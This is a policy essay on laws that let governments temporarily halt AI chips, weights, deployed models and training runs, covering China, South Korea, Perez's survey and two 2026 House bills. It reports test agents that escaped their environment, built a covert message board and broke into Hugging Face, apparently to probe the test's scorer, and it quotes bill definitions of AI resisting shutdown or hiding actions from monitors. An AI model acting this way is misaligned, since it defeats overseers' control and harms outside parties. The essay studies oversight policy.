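China's government can restrict technology exports under its Export Control Law of 2020 and a catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires permission. Article 9 of the law allows temporary controls on items that are not on any list, for up to two years at a time. The government could therefore control the export of a model's weights by announcement, without first amending its permanent lists.

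China's review of Meta's purchase of Manus shows how these powers work together. Manus makes an AI agent that carries out tasks such as research and programming. Its founders started the company in China and moved it to Singapore in 2025. That December, Meta announced that it was buying Manus, reportedly for more than $2 billion. On January 8, 2026, China's Commerce Ministry said it and other agencies would examine whether the deal complied with rules on export controls, technology exports and overseas investment. In March, the authorities reportedly told two of the founders not to leave China.

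In April the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, prohibited the purchase and told the parties to undo it. It acted under the security review of foreign investment, a ground the Commerce Ministry had not mentioned in January. The parties may not carry out an investment during such a review. A general review takes up to 30 working days and a special review up to 60 more. This restriction was of limited use in the Manus case, because the prohibition came about four months after the deal and the company was already in Singapore.

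The restriction on the founders' travel was perhaps the more effective hold, because Manus's value lay largely in its people and their methods, and officials can't stop an engineer's knowledge at a port. It was also much more intrusive than freezing a file, since it restricted two people's freedom of movement during a commercial review.

China has used customs mainly to keep Nvidia's chips out. In October 2025 officers reportedly increased inspections at major ports to find shipments of Nvidia chips, including models that the United States had banned and others that China had told its companies not to buy. In January 2026, just after the United States opened the way for H200 sales, customs officials reportedly told import agents that the chip was not permitted. Within weeks the Chinese government had approved some purchases.

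China's Customs Law lets officers inspect and detain goods that violate import rules, but the government did not publish a rule that banned the H200. Officials warned the agents in advance, which stopped most shipments before there was anything to detain. The buyers could not know whether they faced a ban or a short delay, or what would end it. Anthropic had the same difficulty in June, although it had received a letter.

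### South Korea

South Korea is the only one of the four with a law that mentions an "emergency shutdown" of AI. A 2020 version of Article 60 of its Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization lets the head of any central government agency ask developers, providers and users of an intelligent information service to activate an emergency shutdown. The purpose must be to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. Recipients must comply unless they have good cause not to.

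The Minister of Science and ICT can recommend that companies build in a shutdown function, but the law doesn't require one, so an agency could order a company to activate a function it doesn't have. Perez also doubts that the power would work in a real emergency, because the law spreads it across the whole central government and creates no organization to prepare for its use.

Article 60 would clearly apply if an AI system controlling a chemical plant began to release toxic gas. It is less suited to a training run. The provision addresses developers, so an agency could argue that it covers a model that has started attacking hospitals during training. But a model that may be dangerous in six months does not threaten imminent harm, and a company could cite the lack of immediate danger as a good cause for refusing.

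The AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, did not strengthen this power. It requires operators to manage risks over a system's lifecycle and to monitor and respond to safety accidents. Under Article 40(3), the minister can order a company to stop or correct a violation of these duties. Complying may require the company to take a system out of service, but the order comes after an investigation has found a violation, so it doesn't halt the system during the investigation. The maximum administrative fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government has promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines. The act mentions the older emergency shutdown only in a clause that allows funding for research on how to implement it.

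South Korea's export law gives officials a much better power to hold shipments. Under Article 23 of the Foreign Trade Act, they can order an exporter not to move strategic goods until officials have confirmed that the export is lawful, if this is needed to prevent an illegal export. If there is no time for an order, officials can stop the goods themselves. The law requires them to keep the measure to the minimum necessary. This power matters outside South Korea because the country's companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Model weights are harder to hold under this law because they would first have to count as strategic technology.

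### How Perez counted forty instruments

Perez's wider survey shows the same imbalance. It covers forty instruments whose main purpose is to govern AI: national and regional laws, international agreements, technical standards and the safety frameworks of AI companies. It excludes laws that regulate an older activity in which people now use AI, such as driving, and laws that ban a particular output, such as deepfakes.

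An instrument counted as having a binding stopping requirement if it gave a public authority the power to order a halt, obliged a private party to carry one out, or required that a system be able to stop. An order to end a violation counted if complying might require a company to stop providing the system, which is how South Korea's AI Basic Act qualified. Suspending a single user's account did not count, because the system keeps running for everyone else.

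Seven instruments met the test: the EU's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, the two Chinese measures, the two South Korean acts and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence. The Californian law qualifies because it requires a developer to revoke a customer's license within 96 hours if the customer has modified the system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-generated. Vietnam's law is the most complete of the national ones. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system, and the authorities can also require a suspension.

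The share of seven in forty depends on what Perez counted and how. He counted thirteen American state laws on companion chatbots separately, although they all address the same problem and none requires a stop. If he had counted them as one, the share would have been 25 percent (seven in 28) instead of 17.5 percent. He also included voluntary standards and company policies, which could never have contained a binding public power. It is more telling that only three of the seven, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, provide for stopping a system in operation. In the EU, that power belongs to the businesses that use high-risk systems and the people they assign to oversee them, not to a public authority. The other four provide for stopping a service or its use.

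The survey also excludes laws that weren't written for AI, so the seven don't include the Irish case against X or the American letter to Anthropic, although both interrupted something in practice. An official who needed to act quickly would find more usable powers than Perez counted, mostly in export, customs and investment law.

| Jurisdiction | Chips | Weights or technology | Deployed models | Training runs |
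|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Customs can refuse an unlicensed export of listed items; a member state can suspend a licensed one for up to 10 or 30 working days | A national authority can require a license by informing the exporter | The Commission can request a restriction, withdrawal or recall, and its rules provide for interim orders | No clear power, though the Commission may be able to block the release |
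| Britain | Customs can detain goods during inquiries | License requirements, and interim orders when someone is acquiring the technology | No power written for AI | Possibly emergency regulations, in a grave emergency |
| China | Customs can detain goods, and officials also give unpublished instructions | Export permits, temporary controls for up to two years and investment reviews | Regulators can order a provider to suspend a service | Not covered by the generative AI rules before a public service exists; other laws or informal instructions |
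| South Korea | Officials can stop strategic goods until they confirm that the export is lawful | Export controls, if the weights count as strategic technology | Emergency shutdown against imminent physical harm; orders to end a violation | Possibly emergency shutdown, if lives are in immediate danger |

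## What would a law on temporary holds need to say?

A law on temporary holds would need to specify who can order one, what evidence they need, what has to stop, how long the order lasts and what the company must do to end it. Two House bills from July 2026 cover much of this list. The AI Kill Switch Act is clear about who gives the order, but it sets no end date and doesn't mention training. The FRONTIER Act expressly covers development and gives every order an expiry date, but only a very large danger would justify an order. Neither bill had become law by late November.

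### The AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, is still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Ted Lieu said on November 9 that Congress could pass it before the current term ends in early January, Broadband Breakfast reports. If it doesn't, he would have to introduce the bill again. He would then be helping to set the new majority's agenda, because House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus on November 18.

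The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) applies above two thresholds. The computing power used to develop a system must be worth more than $100 million at cloud prices. The company must also offer such a system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A run on 100,000 chips at $2.50 per chip per hour passes the first threshold after about 17 days.

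Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from producing answers (inference), cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. When writing the detailed rules, the Department of Homeland Security would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing the model, giving it fewer chips or moving customers to an earlier version.

The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to act after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

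- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of an ability, intention or action from the mechanisms that monitor it or shut it down;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

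Only the second kind requires damage, so the Secretary could act on a near miss. But a warning that an incident is likely would not be enough, because the incident must already have happened.

The order must be proportionate to the incident. The company must preserve the model's weights and activity records, because investigators need the weights to work out what went wrong. It must also notify users and confirm that it has complied, which the department then checks. However, the bill doesn't prohibit the company from copying the preserved weights or sending them elsewhere.

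A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force in the meantime. The Secretary has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal, so the company gets a decision within about a week, compared with about three weeks for an appeal against a temporary denial order. But the official who issued the order also decides the petition. The company can separately ask the D.C. Circuit for review, within 60 days of receiving the order. The bill sets no end date for the order and no conditions for lifting it. Anthropic faced the same uncertainty in June, although under the bill Congress would at least have defined when an order could be issued.

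The maximum penalty is $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. A model that earns $10 billion a year brings in about $27 million a day, so obeying could cost a company more than the penalty. The department would need the Attorney General to seek a court order against a company that chose to pay the penalty rather than obey.

### Would it have covered the Hugging Face incident?

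In July 2026 OpenAI tested its models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards. About 1,200 agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) were supposed to work separately. According to Perez, they found a way to communicate, set up a message board and reached the open internet, and about 700 of them broke into Hugging Face's systems. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations, concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the test's automated scorer worked. Hugging Face shut the intruders out but did not know where they had come from. Four days later, OpenAI found that they were its own agents.

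Congressman Ted Lieu presented the bill as a response to this incident, among others. But a covered incident must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking or provoking a system to find its weaknesses.

OpenAI could argue that everything the agents did was part of a structured test, since it had prompted them to look for advanced ways of breaking into computers. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, took a similar view in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), describing a system that did what it was directed to do. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, but it doesn't define "other structured testing", which could include a test whose controls fail.

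The government could answer that the test ended when the agents got out. The public internet is not a controlled environment, and Hugging Face had not agreed to take part. The exclusion is meant to let developers safely provoke bad behavior without triggering an emergency order, and that purpose doesn't extend to damage at another company. OpenAI also hadn't asked the agents to set up a message board or evade the scorer.

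The government's reading makes more sense, but OpenAI would have enough support in the text for a serious court case. Congress could avoid the dispute by adding that the exclusion ends once a system affects people or computers outside the test. Even then, an order could only have prevented another attack, because Hugging Face had stopped this one before OpenAI knew about it.

### Models that are not yet on sale

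Accounts differ on which models were involved in the breach. Broadband Breakfast cites a report that one was a model OpenAI had not released, while Lieu's announcement names GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 that month, after delaying it at the government's request.

If the model was unreleased, OpenAI could argue that the bill doesn't apply, because it covers companies that make "such technology" available to others and earn money from it. Lieu's announcement supports this reading, since it refers to incidents in which a "deployed" model goes rogue.

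The government could reply that these conditions apply to the company, not to each of its models. OpenAI qualifies because of the products it already sells. An unreleased model that cost enough to develop is then a "covered technology", because the definition doesn't mention customers. On this reading, the bill would cover OpenAI's next model but not the first model of a new company with no sales, even if that model were more dangerous.

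The narrower reading is more natural, but the Secretary would have to update both definitions within 90 days and could try to include unreleased models in them. A developer would probably object that the department was rewriting the statute.

It's also unclear whether an order could stop training. The listed actions concern inference, access and shutting a system down. A developer would argue that Congress would have mentioned training, as California's legislature did in SB 1047, if it had meant to include it. But an order "may include" the listed actions, which implies others are possible. The Secretary must also consider requiring companies to be able to reduce the number of chips a system uses.

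An order to stop inference would interrupt some training anyway, because in reinforcement learning the model's attempts at its training tasks are inference. The earlier stage, in which a model learns from existing text, could continue. The bill is therefore more likely to affect the last part of a training run than the first.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), H.R. 9925, on the same day as Lieu's bill. Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model. This power would cover training, as well as models that only the developer's own staff use.

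The model must present an imminent catastrophic risk. This means a foreseeable and material risk that it will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a certain kind, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

The bill covers developers that have started training a model with more than 10^26 operations. But it defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with that much computation, so a developer partway through a run might argue that its model isn't a frontier model yet.

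The Secretary can start with a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination and without a technical assessment. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most, and the Secretary can't issue another on the same facts. To continue the hold, the Secretary must make a written finding and issue a final order, which lasts 90 days. Each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at the time.

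Every order must state the conditions for lifting it. The Secretary must lift it once the developer meets them or the danger has passed, and has 14 days to answer a developer's application. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) adds that the developer can seek an expedited hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to federal court. Each violation would cost up to $10 million per day, and willful violations would be crimes.

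The bill also deals with the checkpoint that a suspended run leaves behind. Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, an order covers any model made by modifying the original weights, as well as later models trained largely on the original's outputs. The order also binds anyone who knows about it and helps the developer get around it, which could include a cloud provider.

A hold would still be expensive with these deadlines. If 100,000 idle chips cost $6 million a day, a 45-day order would cost $270 million, and a subsequent 90-day final order would bring the total to $810 million.

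If the FRONTIER Act had been in force during the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI would have had to report the loss of control even though it happened during a test. But the Secretary could have halted the model only with evidence that it could soon cause harm on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion. The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* criticizes the bill for letting officials see a lot but act only on large events. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent auditing of AI, wants the government to be able to make companies fix known weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. After the incident, Representative Suhas Subramanyam called for adding language to the bill on containing AI systems (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

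Section 8 would also be the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so officials could not use a private export letter for that purpose. But the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic cited foreign military intelligence, and the department could presumably cite that reason again.

According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Obernolte hoped in September for a hearing in November and possibly a floor vote in December. A dispute about state laws may delay the bill more than the emergency power does. As introduced, the bill would prevent states from imposing new duties on developers for audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. Lieu opposes federal standards that would stop states from going further. Trahan published an outline on November 19 that would keep state laws that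 are more protective, but there was no new bill text a week later.

### Other bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act developed from the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June and then split up. Both the draft and the later bill would have independent organizations audit frontier developers. The technology industry group NetChoice objected that the audits could put trade secrets at risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

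The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would work more like a license than a hold, because a developer could continue training a model that it had no permission to release. Developers would have to submit models trained with more than 10^26 operations to an Energy Department testing program before deploying them. They would also have to hand over code, training data and weights on request, and would face fines of at least $1 million a day for noncompliance, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the program would test for dangers such as loss of control and "scheming behavior".

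Bernie Sanders's U.S. Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centers until Congress both passed laws on AI safety, jobs and the environment and expressly ended the moratorium. It would also ban exports of chips for AI data centers to countries without comparable laws. Training could continue in existing data centers. The bill's restrictions would apply whether or not officials suspected wrongdoing.

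The Stop Rogue AI Act, which two House members announced in September, would have a federal standards agency develop ways to discover, track and control AI agents. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes guidelines for organizations but no power to order a stop.

### Aircraft, drug trials, a refinery and a factory

Legislators don't have to invent a hold from nothing, because older laws already contain several versions.

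**Aircraft.** The second Boeing 737 MAX crash happened on March 10, 2019. China grounded the aircraft the next day, and European regulators followed on March 12, when the Federal Aviation Administration still saw no basis for grounding it. The agency grounded it on March 13, after satellite data and evidence from the crash site suggested a similarity to the first crash. The American order lasted 20 months, until the agency approved new flight-control software and pilot training. Boeing could not deliver the planes, but it kept building them until January 2020 and had to store about 400. A law that only stops the use of an AI model would similarly let the developer keep training the next one.

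**Drug trials.** A company that wants to test a new drug on people must apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and wait 30 days. The FDA can then order a halt, called a clinical hold, at any time by phone. It must explain its reasons in writing within 30 days. Once the company has responded to all of them, the FDA has another 30 days to answer.

In July 2016 the FDA halted Juno Therapeutics' trial of a cancer treatment after patients died of brain swelling. Juno blamed a chemotherapy drug it had recently added, and within a week the FDA let the trial continue without that drug. In November two more patients developed fatal swelling, and Juno stopped the trial itself. The FDA had lifted the hold in an orderly way, but the explanation it relied on was wrong or incomplete. Lifting a hold on an AI model because it has a new filter for a known jailbreak carries the same risk, since the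 model may have other weaknesses that nobody has found.

**Air pollution.** An emergency order under the Clean Air Act requires an imminent and substantial danger and can last 60 days. If the Environmental Protection Agency sues within that time, the order continues for another 14 days, or longer if the court agrees. In May 2021 the agency used this power to stop the Limetree Bay refinery on St. Croix, in the U.S. Virgin Islands, after it had sprayed oil droplets on nearby homes. The government went to court on July 12, just before the 60 days ran out. By then the company, which was short of money, had announced that it would close the refinery. An early deadline for going to court gets the case before a judge, but it doesn't protect a company that can't afford to stay shut until then.

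When the Secretary of Labor goes to court over an imminent danger in a workplace, the judge can issue an order without hearing the employer, but that order can last no more than five days. Congress considered letting officials close a workplace themselves and decided against it, but mine inspectors can order miners out of a dangerous area on the spot.

Workers may need to stop dangerous work before officials can act. In *Whirlpool v. Marshall* (1980), the Supreme Court upheld a rule that protects workers who refuse a task because they reasonably fear death or serious injury and have no time to get help from officials. The case began in 1974, when two maintenance workers at an Ohio factory refused to climb onto a wire screen that a colleague had fallen through to his death 12 days earlier. Whirlpool sent them home without pay and reprimanded them. Engineers at an AI laboratory may also be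 the first to see a danger. A House bill to protect AI whistleblowers has been in committee since May 2025.

| Model for a hold | Who orders it | What they need | How long it lasts | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft grounding | The aviation regulator | Evidence of an unsafe condition, which can be preliminary | No fixed limit | The regulator approves a fix |
| Clinical hold | The FDA | Usually an unreasonable risk to participants | No fixed limit, but deadlines for the FDA's answers | The FDA accepts the company's response |
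| Clean Air Act order | The Environmental Protection Agency | Imminent and substantial danger | 60 days, longer if the agency sues | Expiry, or a court decision |
| Workplace order | A federal judge | Danger of death or serious harm before ordinary enforcement could remove it | Five days if the employer gets no notice | Expiry, or the judge's decision |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident that has occurred | No limit stated | Not stated, apart from a successful petition or lawsuit |
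| FRONTIER Act | The Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | 45 days, then 90 days, renewable | The developer meets the stated conditions, or the danger passes |

### Who should decide, and on what evidence?

Both House bills let a cabinet member act before a judge has looked at the evidence. No other arrangement would work for a transfer of weights, which can take less than half an hour, but this one is harder to justify for a training run with 40 days left. A law could let officials stop either one immediately but require a judge to confirm a halt to training within a few days. The Clean Air Act has a similar requirement but allows more time. The government would then have to show its evidence while most of the run could still be saved.

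In June, Anthropic called for a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The FRONTIER Act comes closer to this than Lieu's bill, because the developer would receive written reasons and conditions for release. But it requires a technical assessment only for the final order, and only if the Secretary has already published relevant methods. The LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticizes the bill for doing little to set up the office that would carry it out. A new office without experienced staff would struggle to judge a model's abilities within 45 days.

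Perez proposes giving regulators and independent evaluators an enforceable right to the evidence that a stop depends on. The FRONTIER Act would partly do this by requiring the largest developers to give a licensed auditor access to their records. The auditor would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary about an imminent catastrophic risk. Lieu's bill relies on the company to report its own incidents within 15 days.

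Perez also wants companies to maintain the ability to stop an agent at every point where someone could halt it, and wants officials to have emergency authority over infrastructure, such as the cloud services an agent runs on. In his review of AI incidents, responses to autonomous agents mostly lacked the technical ability to stop them, while responses to economic and social harms mostly lacked legal authority. If that is right, a law that only gives officials more power would do little about an incident like the one at Hugging Face. Two language models did the classification, so the proportions are rough. Finally, Perez proposes fallbacks that don't depend on AI, in case the stop fails or cuts off a service people need.

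### The costs of waiting and of acting

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that governments may lose the ability to restrain AI if they wait too long. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, but running the finished model may take only a few. Governments can watch a few very large data centers much more easily than thousands of small ones, so preventing the training of a dangerous model is easier than controlling its use afterwards. A government also cannot easily prove to its rivals that it has deleted every copy of a model.

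Developers also keep finding ways to train models with less computation. Barnett cites estimates that the amount needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Even at the slowest rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take only

10^26 ÷ (3 × 3) ≈ 1.1 × 10^25

two years later. That is well below the threshold in the FRONTIER Act, which officials could raise but not lower. The bill's sponsors evidently worried about burdening small developers, but Congress would have to amend the law to keep covering equally capable models.

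Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is very worried about advanced AI. His argument is strongest for measures that take years to build, such as tracking chips and monitoring data centers. It gives less support to a power to stop training runs on weak evidence, because a mistaken 45-day hold would cost a great deal without making the next dangerous run easier to find.

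Thierer objects that officials probably could not use a kill switch quickly in a real emergency, and are far more likely to use it wrongly. He also expects companies to do only what the law requires instead of competing to be safer. *Reason* compares AI with commercial drones, an industry that it says American regulators held back with years of approvals and paperwork. President Trump's objection is broader. He wrote in September that strong regulation would bankrupt AI companies, and he has called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", WLRN reports.

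The fear of abuse is reasonable, because the government has punished Anthropic for a policy disagreement, according to one federal judge. But officials can already stop a model with a private export letter or press a company to delay a model. A statute that required a defined trigger, written reasons and an early hearing would give them less room for abuse than they have now, provided it also barred the informal routes. The two House bills would not prevent officials from making requests backed by threats.

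The strength of the objection about competitiveness depends on how often officials use the power and how long each hold lasts. A hold on an American laboratory doesn't bind its Chinese competitors, which could catch up if it were long. A hold of a few days would make little difference to a race measured in months. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports Lieu's bill, argues that reliable controls would help American companies sell AI for riskier uses. That may be true of the technical ability to shut a system down, which customers would also want. The argument is less convincing for a government power to switch off a product that a customer's business depends on, as Legion LegalTech found in June.

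### How a company gets permission to resume

In the Boeing case, the aviation regulator waited until it understood the cause and had tested the repair, which took 20 months. In the Juno case, the FDA accepted a plausible explanation within days, and more patients died. AI developers often can't fully explain why a model behaved as it did, so a rule that required a complete explanation could make a temporary hold permanent. But a rule that accepted any fix for the observed behavior would be too easy to satisfy.

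A law could instead require the developer to pass specified tests, have outsiders repeat them, and accept closer monitoring for a period after it resumes. For the Hugging Face agents, the developer might have to show that the agents could no longer communicate with one another or reach the internet from the test environment. Engineers could check both without knowing why the agents had attacked the company.

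The developer could also resume in stages. Perez notes that Anthropic's models returned in steps that depended on evidence, and that existing laws on stopping AI contain almost nothing about how to restart it. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary lift an order in part, or limit it to particular users, purposes or missing safeguards. A laboratory could then continue training in an isolated data center while still barred from releasing the model or using it on the open internet.
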